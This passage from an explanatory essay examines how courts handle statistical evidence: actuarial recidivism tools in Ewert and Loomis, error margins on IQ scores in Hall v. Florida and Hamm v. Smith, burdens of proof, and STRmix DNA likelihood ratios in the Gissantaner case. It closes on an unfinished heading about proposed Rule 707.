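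At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools were probably less valid for Indigenous people to some degree. He could not say whether the problem was tolerable, profound or somewhere in between. An appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that the tools gave false results, or were likely to. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he didn't have to show this. The service had known about the concern since 2000, had stopped using some other tools on Indigenous prisoners for similar reasons, and could have studied these five. The Court found that the service had breached its duty by doing no research on them.

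The same uncertainty defeated Ewert's constitutional claim that the service had deprived him of liberty arbitrarily. To succeed, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the goal of predicting risk, and a tool with a bias of unknown size might still predict fairly well. His equality claim also failed because nobody had shown that the tools actually overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, or that they led to harsher treatment for that reason. He also asked the court to recognise a new constitutional principle that the state must obey the law, but he offered no detailed argument for it.

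The result in Ewert depended on who had to resolve the doubt. Not knowing the size of the bias counted against the prison service under the statute, which required it to investigate a credible problem, but against Ewert under the constitution, because he had to prove harm. In Loomis, Wisconsin had no local validation study either, and the court responded by warning judges about the missing study.

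If the prison service wants to keep using the tools, the judgment requires it to study whether and how far they perform differently for Indigenous offenders. Depending on the results, it may have to change how it uses them or stop. The court's summary for the public, *Case in Brief* (2018), puts the requirement more strongly, stating that prison authorities "must show" that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. The court called the research challenging but feasible, and the sample size needed supports that. To estimate a reoffending rate of around 35 percent in one risk category to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need to follow about 350 Indigenous offenders in that category alone.

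### Can a group rate apply to one person?

Hart had already made a much broader attack on actuarial tools. With his colleagues Michie and Cooke, he argued in 2007 that even if the estimate for a group is fairly precise, the estimate for one of its members is too imprecise to be useful. They began with a standard formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ people, its limits are

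$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

When $n$ is the number of people in a VRAG category, this gives an ordinary interval for the group's rate. To get an interval for one person, they set $n$ to 1 and left $\hat p$ unchanged.

| VRAG category | People | Reoffended | Interval for the group | "Individual" interval |
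|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 8% | 4–17% | 0–82% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 7 | 74 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

The individual intervals overlap almost completely, and the three psychologists concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals. Mossman (2015) writes in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* that many forensic professionals found the argument persuasive.

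The mathematics is wrong. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, objected that the 35 percent came from 116 people, so the formula is meaningless when $n = 1$. A sample of one person can only show a rate of 0 or 100 percent. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean when only a person's risk category is known.

An example from the 2007 article shows the mistake. A player wins if a card from an ordinary deck is not a diamond. The probability of winning is 75 percent, but the article gives a 95 percent interval of 12 to 99 percent for a single deal. As Mossman observes, anyone who knows what is in a deck knows that the probability is exactly 75 percent. The player can't be confident of winning, since 75 percent isn't close to 100, but the probability itself is not in doubt.

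In *Authors' reply* (2007), Hart, Michie and Cooke admitted that they had improvised their method. They blamed the tools' developers for not using statistical models that allowed a proper calculation, and argued that the margins of error were large, unknown or impossible to calculate. Hart and Cooke later applied logistic regression, a standard way of modelling yes-or-no outcomes, to data on 90 sex offenders and again found large margins of error.

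Dawid, the statistician whose work on individual risk came up in connection with the X-ray system, discusses those intervals with Imrey in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015). They explain that the later intervals were valid, but described the average risk of everyone with the same score. The intervals were wide largely because the study was small, and more data would narrow them. Imrey and Dawid also reanalysed the VRAG figures using the fact that risk rises steadily from one category to the next. By the critics' own test, they could tell five risk levels apart instead of three.

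Medical researchers calculate the same kind of interval. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a guide to planning studies for clinical prediction models, includes an example with uncertainty intervals for individual risk. The example has three yes-or-no predictors, so it has only eight possible intervals, one for each combination of answers.

### A rate of 40 percent

Suppose a study of about 370 people in one risk category finds that 40 percent reoffended within five years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 45 percent. If a judge predicts that no one in the category will reoffend, the judge will be wrong for about 40 percent of them. A study of 9,200 people would narrow the interval to between 39 and 41 percent, but the judge would be wrong just as often.

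A prediction interval is a range for the next observation rather than for the group's rate. For one person, the only possible observations are reoffending and not reoffending. If the risk is 40 percent, an interval that will be right 95 percent of the time has to include both outcomes, so it can't help the judge predict which will occur.

Someone might instead want an interval for this person's own underlying risk, on the assumption that the people in a category differ. Let $Y$ be 1 if a person reoffends and 0 if not, and let $R$ be that person's own risk. Then

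$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[R(1-R)] + \mathrm{Var}(R).$$

When the average risk is 40 percent, the total is always 0.24. If everyone's risk is 40 percent, the whole total comes from the first term, which represents chance. If 40 of every 100 people are certain to reoffend and the other 60 are certain not to, it all comes from the second term. A study that records one outcome per person would produce the same results in both cases. This is why Imrey and Dawid say that an interval for a person's own risk requires further data or assumptions about how people in the group differ.

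The 40 percent estimate can still be useful. Mossman and Sellke consider a policy of confining people whose estimated risk is above some threshold. If the threshold were 30 percent, the whole interval would be above it and more data would almost certainly not change the decision, but more data might change it if the threshold were 42 percent. Whether a society should confine people on this basis is a moral question, and Mossman objects to doing so.

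The law rarely states the threshold. Many US states allow the confinement of sex offenders who are "likely" to commit another sexual offence, and Mossman notes that courts disagree about what percentage this means. The standard of proof is separate from this threshold. Suppose a statute required clear and convincing evidence that someone was more likely than not to commit another violent act. In the VRAG's seventh category, 41 of 74 people committed one. With a uniform prior, the probability that the category's true rate is above 50 percent is about 82 percent. That would meet the ordinary civil standard, but it might not be clear and convincing.

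Hart and his colleagues were right that nobody can confidently predict what one person will do at a risk of 40 percent, but the larger practical danger is that the 40 percent may not apply to the person's group. The interval of 35 to 45 percent assumes that the new offender comes from the same population as the people in the study. In the VRAG replication, the average error was 21 points, about four times the interval's 5-point margin. Hart's narrower argument in Ewert, that nobody had checked the tools on Indigenous prisoners, is therefore much stronger than his argument about individual intervals.

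### Later rulings

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts. In *State v. Gordon* (2018) and *State v. Headley* (2019), Iowa's highest court allowed judges to consider risk scores in presentence reports. It left the due process question open because the defendants hadn't raised it at sentencing. A Kansas appeals court required more disclosure in *State v. Walls* (2017), holding that a defendant was entitled to see his complete risk assessment.

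In *Ewert*, the court declared that the prison service had broken the law, but it did not overturn any decision about Ewert himself. He would have to challenge each decision separately. The ruling has had some influence on sentencing. In *R. v. Natomagan* (2022), the Alberta Court of Appeal considered the same concern about actuarial scores when it reviewed the sentence of an Indigenous man whom a judge had declared a dangerous offender.

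Some American courts have gone further than Loomis and excluded group statistics altogether. Slobogin cites decisions from Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana that rejected such evidence because it wasn't about the particular defendant. Indiana's highest court later encouraged judges to use risk tools, in a 2010 decision that the Wisconsin court quoted with approval in Loomis.

The US Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Diaz v. United States* (2024), in which a driver said she didn't know there were drugs in her car. The majority allowed an expert to testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying, because this was not an opinion about her state of mind. The dissenters asked how the testimony could then be relevant. Slobogin answers that nearly all expert knowledge comes from studying other people, including what doctors know about the symptoms of schizophrenia.

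Slobogin would admit group evidence on stricter terms than the Wisconsin court set in Loomis. An independent body would decide in advance whether a tool was valid, checking both how well it ranks people by risk and whether its predicted reoffending rates are correct. The people in its validation study would have to resemble the defendant, and experts could not call someone "likely" to reoffend without supporting data. He argues that the court recognised the need for a matching population but failed to require one, and that protecting the trade secret made the match harder to check.

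## The error margin around one person's score: Hall v. Florida and Hamm v. Smith

The US Supreme Court cases *Hall v. Florida* (2014) and *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) deal directly with how to apply a legal cut-off to a score with a known margin of error, a problem that the judges in *Loomis* and *Ewert* mostly avoided. They matter here for that reason, even though they concern IQ tests, which psychologists give individually and which are not automated decision systems.

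In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, and left the states to decide who qualifies. The usual definition has three parts: significantly subaverage intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with the skills of daily life (adaptive deficits), and onset before age 18. For the first part, many states look for an IQ of about 70 or below. The average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so 70 is two standard deviations below average.

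The same person will score a little differently on different days, depending on health, surroundings, practice and lucky guesses. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of this variation. A person's "true" score, in the statistical sense, is the average they would get over a long run of independent tests. *Hall* gives average standard errors of 2.16 points for one common adult test and 2.30 for another. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval around a score $X$ is

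$$X \pm 1.96 \times \text{SEM}.$$

### Florida's cut-off of 70

Freddie Lee Hall was on Florida's death row for a 1978 murder. He had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years. The sentencing court excluded two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, and the other seven ran from 71 to 80. His teachers and several clinicians had described him as intellectually disabled, but Florida case law barred prisoners without an IQ score of 70 or below from presenting any other evidence of intellectual disability.

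The US Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because it treated the score as conclusive when professionals would consider other evidence, and because it ignored the score's imprecision. The Court held that when a score falls within the test's margin of error, the defendant must be able to present further evidence, including evidence of adaptive deficits. It did not decide whether Hall was disabled.

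The majority left the width of the margin unclear. It gave the 95 percent range for a score of 71 as 66 to 76, and let defendants who scored up to 75 present further evidence. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, pointed out that the 75 came from manuals that put a single standard error at three to five points. The standard error on Hall's most recent test was 2.16 points, so a 95 percent interval around 75 would go no lower than 70.8. Alito could not tell whether the Court meant a fixed limit of 75, a margin of one standard error or a margin of two.

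In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court applied *Hall* to a score of 74 with a range of 69 to 79. Because the range reached 70, the Texas court had to consider the prisoner's adaptive functioning.

### Where the true score lies

According to *Hall*, the standard error lets clinicians calculate a range "within which one may say an individual's true IQ score lies". By definition, 95 percent intervals contain the true score only about 95 times in 100. The Court's wording doesn't mention the intervals that miss, and it would apply equally to intervals of one standard error, which miss about a third of the time. The Court also quoted an American Psychological Association brief that expressed 95 percent confidence that the *measured* score falls within the range, but the measured score always does, because psychologists build the range around it.

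Alito converted the intervals into probabilities. With a standard error of 2 points, he wrote, someone who scores 72 has roughly a 17 percent chance of having a true IQ of 70 or below, and someone who scores 74 has about a 2.5 percent chance. But a state may require a defendant to prove intellectual disability by a preponderance of the evidence, which means a probability above 50 percent. Alito thought the majority had lowered that threshold to 17 or even 2.5 percent.

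His figures are posterior probabilities, so they depend on a prior, which he doesn't mention. With a flat prior and a standard error of 2.3 points, a score of 74 gives

$$P(\text{true score} \le 70) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{70-74}{2.3}\right) \approx 0.04,$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. So there is about a 4 percent chance that the true score is 70 or below, even though the 95 percent interval, from 69.5 to 78.5, includes 70.

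The prior matters much less here than it did for the X-ray system, because the test is precise enough to outweigh most reasonable starting beliefs. If the person comes from the general population, the probability falls to about 2 percent. If people who raise these claims have true scores that average 65, with a standard deviation of 10, it rises to about 6 percent.

With a flat prior, a true score of 70 or below is more likely than not only if the measured score is below 70. At exactly 70, the chance is even. Florida's cut-off was therefore close to the preponderance standard applied to one score alone. Under *Hall*, a score of 74 is low enough to require a hearing if the state uses a 95 percent interval. The two rules don't conflict because they apply at different stages. The interval in *Hall* determines when a court may stop hearing evidence, while the preponderance standard determines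 who wins after the court has heard it. A 4 percent chance that the true score is 70 or below is a poor basis for finding someone disabled, but it may justify hearing more evidence before an execution.

Alito reasonably replied that Florida already allowed for error by letting prisoners take several tests. If the errors are independent, someone with a true score of exactly 70 has only about a 6 percent chance of scoring above 70 four times in a row. The majority answered that a flawed test, or a consistently flawed way of giving it, could produce the same wrong score repeatedly.

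### Five scores in Hamm v. Smith

Alabama sentenced Joseph Clifton Smith to death for a murder in 1997. To escape execution, he had to prove each part of the definition of intellectual disability by a preponderance of the evidence. Alabama's courts describe the first part as "an IQ of 70 or below". His five IQ scores were 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74.

The first two scores came from Smith's school records. The psychologist who recorded the 72 in 1998 testified that his IQ could be as low as 69 or as high as 75, a range of only one standard error either way. Smith's own expert later reported the 78 with a 95 percent interval of 72 to 83. The state's expert reported the last 74 with a 95 percent interval of 70 to 79 and a 90 percent interval of 71 to 78. Whether the interval for that score reached 70 depended on the confidence level, which *Hall* does not specify.

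In 2021 a federal district court called the question of Smith's intellectual functioning a "close case". It could not confidently dismiss his lowest score as an outlier or disregard the standard errors, so it also considered his schooling and daily life. It then found by a preponderance of the evidence that he was intellectually disabled. A federal appeals court agreed in 2023, reasoning that Smith needed to show only that the lower end of his range was 70 or less. Alito had feared this reading of *Hall*, which treated an interval that touched the cut-off as proof. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling and asked the appeals court to explain it. The appeals court rejected the lowest-score rule, said it had taken a "holistic approach", and upheld the finding again.

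The Supreme Court then agreed to decide how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores. On 21 May 2026, it dismissed the case in one sentence, without a ruling, so the finding in Smith's favour stands. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) notes that the Court has still not resolved whether and how states may consider scores from multiple tests.

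Alabama had argued that courts must combine the scores, because Smith had to prove an IQ of 70 or below and no single score could settle that. It suggested taking the average (74.6), the median (74) or the highest score (78), calculating a composite, or finding where the error ranges overlap. Smith argued that courts should weigh the scores together with expert testimony and other evidence of his intellectual functioning. He accepted that a combined score could be part of that evidence. But at oral argument, according to Alito, his lawyer gave no consistent answer about when scores alone would be enough to reject a claim.

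Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, supported the dismissal. She wrote that no expert in the case, including the state's own, had combined the scores by any of Alabama's methods, and that apparently no state legislature, state court or federal appeals court had adopted Alabama's rule. She also defended the district court's approach, citing a professional handbook that recommends looking at the 95 percent interval for each score and using clinical judgement to interpret the scores together.

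Alito, again in dissent, wanted to send the case back for a fresh analysis by any sound method. He described three such methods: a composite score, the median if all the 95 percent intervals overlap, and an expert's judgement about where the scores cluster. Three other justices joined that part of his opinion, but only Justice Clarence Thomas joined the part that criticised the lower courts' reasoning. Thomas also wrote separately, calling for *Atkins* to be overruled.

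Alito's criticism of the lowest-score rule is convincing. Under the bell curve, a measured score is about seven times as probable if the true score is at the centre of the 95 percent interval as if it is at the edge. The rule also becomes easier to satisfy with each additional test. If someone's true score is 78, one test's interval has about a 6 percent chance of reaching down to 70, but the chance that at least one of five will is 28 percent. Alito also objected that the appeals court had found only that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 or below, when Smith had to prove that it was.

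### What combining the scores does

Smith's five scores vary by about as much as expected with a standard error of 2.3. If their errors are independent, the standard error of their average is $2.3/\sqrt{5}$, or 1.03 points. The average of 74.6 is then almost four and a half standard errors above 70, and the probability that the true score is 70 or below drops from 4 percent to about 4 in a million.

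That would make Alabama's case overwhelming, but errors that affect all five tests don't average out. Suppose the tests share an error with a typical size of 3 points, in addition to their separate errors of 2.3 points. Even an unlimited number of tests averaging 74.6 would leave about a 6 percent chance that the true score is 70 or below. Agreement among the scores can't rule this out, because a shared error shifts them all by the same amount.

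The last column of the table shows how strong the other evidence would have to be, as a likelihood ratio, to raise the probability to 50 percent.

| Scores considered | Chance of a true score of 70 or below | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| One score of 74, no shared error | 4% | 23 |
| One score of 74, shared error of 3 points | 15% | 6 |
| All five scores, no shared error | 0.0004% | about 250,000 |
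| All five scores, shared error of 3 points | 7% | 13 |

Some errors push scores in a known direction. Alito cited psychologists who consider higher scores more reliable because, in their view, anxiety, poor sleep or lack of effort can lower a score and nothing can raise it. But *Hall* lists practice and lucky guessing, which can both raise scores, among the reasons scores vary. If practice had added 4 points to each of Smith's last two scores, his corrected average would be 73.0.

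Sotomayor quoted a brief from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which argued that regression to the mean makes the true score likely to be *lower* when several scores cluster far below 100. For someone drawn from the general population, regression to the mean works the other way, since an unusually low score probably includes some bad luck. However, a different effect partly supports the association's conclusion. Few people do badly on several different tests, so someone who does ranks lower overall than on any one of them. A composite score takes this into account. For $k$ tests whose scores have an average correlation of $r$ across the population, it is

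$$C = 100 + \frac{\sum (X_i - 100)}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)r}}.$$

If the tests correlate at 0.9, Smith's composite score would be 73.5. At 0.8 it would be 72.3, with the lower end of the 95 percent interval just above 70, and at 0.75 it would be 71.6, with an interval from 69.3 to 73.9. Alito calls this method mathematically rigorous and would let courts reject a claim when the interval is entirely above 70. So under the first of his methods, the result could depend on how closely the tests correlate, and nobody in the case had calculated a composite.

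The justices also disagreed about what the other evidence could prove. *Moore* had stopped Texas from using facts about a prisoner, such as possible depression on the day of the test, to narrow the range for his true IQ. Alito argued that Smith's trouble with shopping and keeping a bank account was even less relevant to his IQ than those facts. Sotomayor replied that the district court had accepted the full ranges and used the other evidence to assess his intellectual functioning.

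The district court's decision is hard to defend as a finding about Smith's true IQ score, because trouble with shopping seems unlikely to be 23 times, or even 13 times, as common at an IQ of 69 as at 74. The decision makes more sense as a finding about the disability itself, which *Hall* calls "a condition, not a number". If 70 defines the first part of the condition, Alabama has a much stronger argument, but if the score is only evidence of the condition, Smith's argument is at least as good. The dismissal also left open which view of the score is right.

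### Is a burden of proof a confidence level?

In his *Hall* dissent, Alito remarked that it would be simple to devise a 51 percent confidence interval. Such an interval doesn't match a burden of proof of just over 50 percent, despite the similar numbers. With a standard error of 2.3, it extends 1.6 points either side of the score. For a score of 71.6, it would reach 70, but the probability of a true score of 70 or below would be only about 25 percent.

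Legal scholars had already argued about this in the 1980s. In 1985, Neil Cohen proposed that a party with the burden of proof should win only if the whole confidence interval around the probability that its story is true lies above the required threshold. He was trying to explain a familiar puzzle. Suppose 501 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo got in without paying, and the organiser sues one spectator with no other evidence. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1 percent, but Cohen assumed that a court would reject the claim.

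David Kaye, who also co-wrote the judges' reference guide on statistics, called this theory incoherent in *Apples and Oranges* (1987). He objected that a confidence interval describes sampling error in an estimate, such as the share of working chips in a batch, while a burden of proof concerns how strongly the judge or jury should believe a claim. Cohen had also read a 95 percent interval as having a 95 percent chance of containing the true value. Kaye answered the rodeo puzzle by arguing that the organiser could easily have obtained better evidence, and that an unexplained failure to do so counts against the claim. In *Do We Need a Calculus of Weight to Understand Proof*, a reply to a different Cohen, Kaye argued that a burden of proof needs no separate measure of the amount of evidence.

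Kaye tested the theory on one of Cohen's examples, in which a seller of computer chips must prove that a chip lost in the post worked. In a simplified version, the chip came from one of two machines. Half the chips from the worse machine work, compared with 60 percent from the better one, and the worse machine makes twice as many batches. The seller tests 100 chips from the same batch as the lost chip, and the court must decide which machine made the batch. The table gives Kaye's approximate error rates for three rules.

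| Rule for choosing the better machine | Working chips needed | Error if it was the worse machine | Error if it was the better machine | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a 5% error rate for the worse machine | 58 | 5% | 34% | 15% |
| Make the two error rates equal | 56 | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| Choose the more probable machine | 57 | 8% | 27% | 14% |

Cohen favoured the second rule because he thought it treated both parties equally. But the third leads to the fewest mistakes overall, so it is the rule the law should use if a wrong verdict for either side counts as equally bad. It is also the only one that takes into account how many batches each machine makes.

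Kaye is right that a confidence level can't replace a burden of proof, as IQ scores show. If Cohen's approach applied, at the 95 percent level he uses in his examples, the prisoner would need a score of 66 or lower for the whole one-sided interval to fall below 70. Under the preponderance standard with a flat prior, a score of 69 would be enough.

The "above 50 percent" reading has its own problem when a party must prove several things, as Smith did. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* gives an example in which three independent parts of a claim each have a probability of 60 percent, so the probability that all three are true is only 21.6 percent. A party could therefore prove every part of a claim that was probably false as a whole.

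Kaye's reasoning also suggests that 50 percent may be the wrong threshold for an execution. It is the right one when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly executing a disabled person is $k$ times as bad as wrongly sparing someone who isn't disabled, a court should spare the prisoner whenever the probability of disability exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

For $k = 9$, the threshold is 10 percent. If the case depended only on whether the true IQ was 70 or below, a single score of 74 would not meet the threshold at a probability of 4 percent, but would meet it at 15 percent, the probability with a shared error of 3 points.

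## Software as evidence: STRmix and the error-rate test

In the IQ cases, the main dispute was over what the scores proved. With most technical evidence, a court must first decide whether the jury may hear it, and in US federal courts that decision is the judge's. Courts have made this decision many times about STRmix, a program that crime laboratories use to interpret mixtures of DNA from several people. In 2019 a federal judge in Michigan excluded a STRmix result, and in 2021 an appeals court reversed her ruling.

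### What the judge has to find

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that an expert's knowledge help the jury and that the testimony rest on sufficient facts or data. The expert must also use reliable principles and methods and apply them reliably to the case. The rule sets no maximum error rate for a reliable method.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges deciding whether to admit scientific testimony consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether its field generally accepts it. The Court also listed the method's "known or potential" error rate and any standards controlling its use. The word "potential" leaves room for methods whose error rate nobody has measured precisely.

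Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show the judge that each of the rule's requirements is more likely than not met. This was already the law, but it wasn't in the rule's text. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rule changes for the federal judiciary, many courts had left these requirements for the jury to weigh instead of checking them first.

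The "more likely than not" standard applies to the judge's view of the method and its application, not to the probability that the result is correct. A judge who is 60 percent convinced that a program is reliable and was reliably applied should admit its output, whether that output is weak or overwhelming evidence.

### A likelihood ratio of 49 million

After a 911 call about an argument between neighbours, police found a pistol in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so he could not legally possess a gun. The state police laboratory found DNA from three people on the pistol. STRmix estimated that they had contributed 68, 25 and 7 percent of the DNA. The smallest share was about 49 picograms, the amount in 8 or 9 cells. STRmix compared Gissantaner's DNA with the smallest contributor's profile and produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million.

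The ratio compares how well two explanations account for the same data:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{an unrelated person contributed instead})}.$$

In a simplified example, the third person's DNA at one place on the genome fits one person in ten. The suspect's DNA will fit if he contributed, and has a one in ten chance of fitting if he didn't, so the ratio is 10. Ratios from independent places multiply, so six places with this ratio give a million. Real mixtures are messier, because contributors share variants and the variants of someone who left little DNA may not show up. STRmix considers many possible combinations of contributors' DNA and gives more weight to those that better explain the laboratory's measurements.

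A ratio of a million does not mean that the odds are a million to one that the suspect contributed. As with the X-ray system, the ratio multiplies the odds that held before the evidence:

$$\text{odds after} = LR \times \text{odds before}.$$

The table shows the probability that the suspect contributed if the other evidence makes him no more likely to be the contributor than any of a number of unrelated people.

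| Other possible contributors | Ratio of 1 million | Ratio of 49 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.998% |
| 1 million | 50% | 98% |
| 10 million | 9% | 83% |
| 250 million (roughly all US adults) | 0.4% | 16% |

The prosecutor's fallacy is treating the likelihood ratio as the odds that the suspect is the source of the DNA. The mistake matters most when police find a suspect by searching a large database and have little other evidence against him. It matters less in Gissantaner's case, because few people can have had access to the chest in his house. If the ratio is right, some of the DNA was almost certainly his.

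Finding Gissantaner's DNA on the gun would not by itself prove the crime, which was possessing it. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Judge Sutton (2021) pointed out that the cells could have reached the pistol after the roommates shook hands or touched the same object. Suppose a trace this small would turn up 30 percent of the time if Gissantaner had handled the gun, and 10 percent of the time if he had only shared a house with its owner. The likelihood ratio for handling it would then be 3, even if the ratio for contributing DNA were 49 million.

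Sutton defined the ratio correctly and warned that it doesn't give the probability of illegal possession. But he also described the software as a way to measure the probability that a particular person's DNA is in a mixture. That is a posterior probability, which can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

### Why the trial judge excluded it

In *U.S. v. Gissantaner* (2019), in the Western District of Michigan, both sides hired experts, and the trial judge, Janet Neff, appointed two more. Her experts agreed that STRmix was reliable in general but disagreed about this sample, and she excluded the result.

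Neff's main concern was internal validation, in which a laboratory tests its own copy of the software on mixtures whose contributors it knows. The Michigan laboratory's summary mentioned no mixture with a contributor as minor as the third one in this case. The laboratory later supplied data showing that it had tested such mixtures, but didn't include the likelihood ratios or false-positive rates. Neff also wanted more studies independent of the software's developers, and noted that STRmix was still controversial among computer scientists. In the appeal, forensic evidence scholars filed a brief on how courts should consider testing and peer review (summarised in Duke Law, 2020).

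### Why the appeals court reversed

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, held that Neff had misunderstood three of the *Daubert* factors. A method is testable if someone can check it against known answers, even if the existing tests have flaws. Peer review doesn't require independent authors, and general acceptance doesn't require unanimity. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed STRmix, at least two of them by people unconnected with its development, and more than 45 US laboratories used it. One of Neff's two experts was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's own expert, so the disagreement between Neff's experts meant less than she had thought.

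On the error rate, Sutton relied on a study of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture. STRmix excluded 99.1 percent of them. For faint contributors, he cited tests of four mixtures by the Michigan laboratory:

| Mixture tested | Minor contributor's share | Minor contributor's DNA |
|---|---|---|
| From the original validation | 4% | not given |
| From the original validation | not given | 26 picograms |
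| Made in the laboratory, later data | 3.2% | 32 picograms |
| From a real case, later data | 4% | 10 picograms |
| The sample from the pistol | 7% | 49 picograms |

The FBI had also tested STRmix on mixtures with smaller shares and amounts of DNA than those on the pistol. A compilation from 31 laboratories included mixtures with small minor contributors too.

These tests are good evidence that laboratories had tried the software on samples at least as hard as this one, but they don't show how often it was wrong on such samples, which is what Neff wanted to know. Sutton thought that any missing rates were a matter for cross-examination, and that Neff should have accepted the government's offer of more data if she wanted it. The second point is fair, but he was less convincing when he found it puzzling that Neff would trust STRmix's figure of 7 percent and then doubt its results for 7 percent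 contributors. A rough estimate of a contributor's share of the DNA can be enough to show that the share is too small for the software to analyze reliably.

The 2023 amendment would probably not have changed the result, because Sutton also found that the laboratory had applied reliable methods reliably. But it does make it harder to defend his reasoning that disputes about the adequacy of testing are generally for cross-examination. The amendment was meant to stop judges from passing such questions to the jury before deciding whether the evidence meets the rule.

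### What an error rate of 0.9 percent covers

In the study of 300,000 people, a false inclusion meant any likelihood ratio that pointed towards someone who hadn't contributed. About 2,700 of them were falsely included, mostly with low ratios. Gissantaner's ratio was 49 million, so a jury would want to know how often a non-contributor gets a ratio that high.

If the program's statistical model is correct, theory supplies a limit. Any result with a ratio of at least $x$ is at least $x$ times as probable from a contributor as from a non-contributor, and the probabilities for contributors can't add up to more than 1. Therefore

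$$P(LR \ge x \mid \text{did not contribute}) \le \frac{1}{x}.$$

Under the model, fewer than one non-contributor in 49 million should get a likelihood ratio of 49 million or more. The study is far too small to check that limit. Even if none of the 300,000 people had reached that ratio, the rule of three would support a limit of only about one in 100,000. A ratio that rare among non-contributors would still be strong evidence against a suspect, but the limit is 490 times as high as the model's. The rule also assumes independent comparisons. If researchers compared many people with the same few mixtures, the results are not independent, as with many glucose readings from a few patients.

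Neither limit includes mistakes made before the data reach the software. If a laboratory mislabels or contaminates one sample in 10,000, that error rate is much higher than one in 49 million.

### The 2016 council report

In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The report argued that a forensic method is scientifically valid only if suitable studies have measured how often it is wrong. It also said that experts should report the false-positive rate with its one-sided upper 95 percent confidence bound. For example, fingerprint examiners in an FBI study made 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons, a rate of one in 604 with an upper bound of one in 306.

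The bound matters even more in a small study. Suppose a laboratory tests STRmix on mixtures with faint contributors, compares each mixture with one non-contributor, and counts how often the software wrongly includes that person. The table gives the upper bound on the false-positive rate.

| Mixtures tested | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
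| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

A laboratory that tested 30 mixtures and found no errors could truthfully report an observed error rate of zero, although the true rate might be almost one in ten. If the four mixtures that Sutton cited were the only evidence, and the software had judged all of them correctly, the upper bound on the true error rate would be 53 percent. One of the four came from a real case, so nobody can be certain who contributed to it.

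The council said STRmix and its main competitor, TrueAllele, appeared reliable for mixtures of three people if the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. It wanted more evidence, preferably from independent researchers, before courts relied on the programs beyond that range. The third contributor in Gissantaner's case supplied 7 percent, well below the limit. Sutton quoted the report's description of such software as "a major improvement over purely subjective interpretation". He cited the report only by its number in the court record and did not mention the 20 percent limit.

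Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the report's recommendations on admissibility. The National District Attorneys Association accused the council of ignoring a large body of research and intruding on the role of the courts. In January 2021 the department published a longer reply, which disputed that only one kind of study can establish validity. The reply focused mainly on the council's treatment of methods such as fingerprint and firearms comparison.

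STRmix's developers and their colleagues published the compilation of data from 31 laboratories that Sutton later cited, and described it in the title as a response to the council. It covered 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people. This was a better answer than the prosecutors gave, because pooling results is the obvious remedy when each laboratory has tested only a few difficult samples. However, a large total can't establish the error rate for faint contributors unless enough of the mixtures contain them, and the laboratories that supplied the data already used the software.

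A single error rate also describes STRmix less well than it describes a fingerprint examiner who declares a match, because STRmix reports a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 for a non-contributor and a ratio of 3 million would both count as errors, though only the second is likely to mislead a jury. Validation studies could report a separate error rate, with its upper bound, for each range of ratios.

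### Fit to be heard

A jury may still reject evidence that a judge has admitted. Sutton left Gissantaner free to attack the laboratory's work, test the software himself and argue that 8 or 9 cells could have reached the gun indirectly. The trial judge could control how lawyers described the ratio if she feared it would mislead the jury. The government would still have to prove possession beyond a reasonable doubt.

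Admission is therefore a much narrower decision than the FDA's authorisation of a medical device. It concerns one result, on the evidence that two parties chose to present, and nobody has to monitor the software afterwards. But each ruling can support later ones. To show that STRmix was generally accepted, Sutton cited nine earlier decisions that had admitted it, and later judges can add his ruling to the list. A program can gain a reputation in the courts for accuracy this way even if no new study has measured its error rate.

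### Proposed Rule 707

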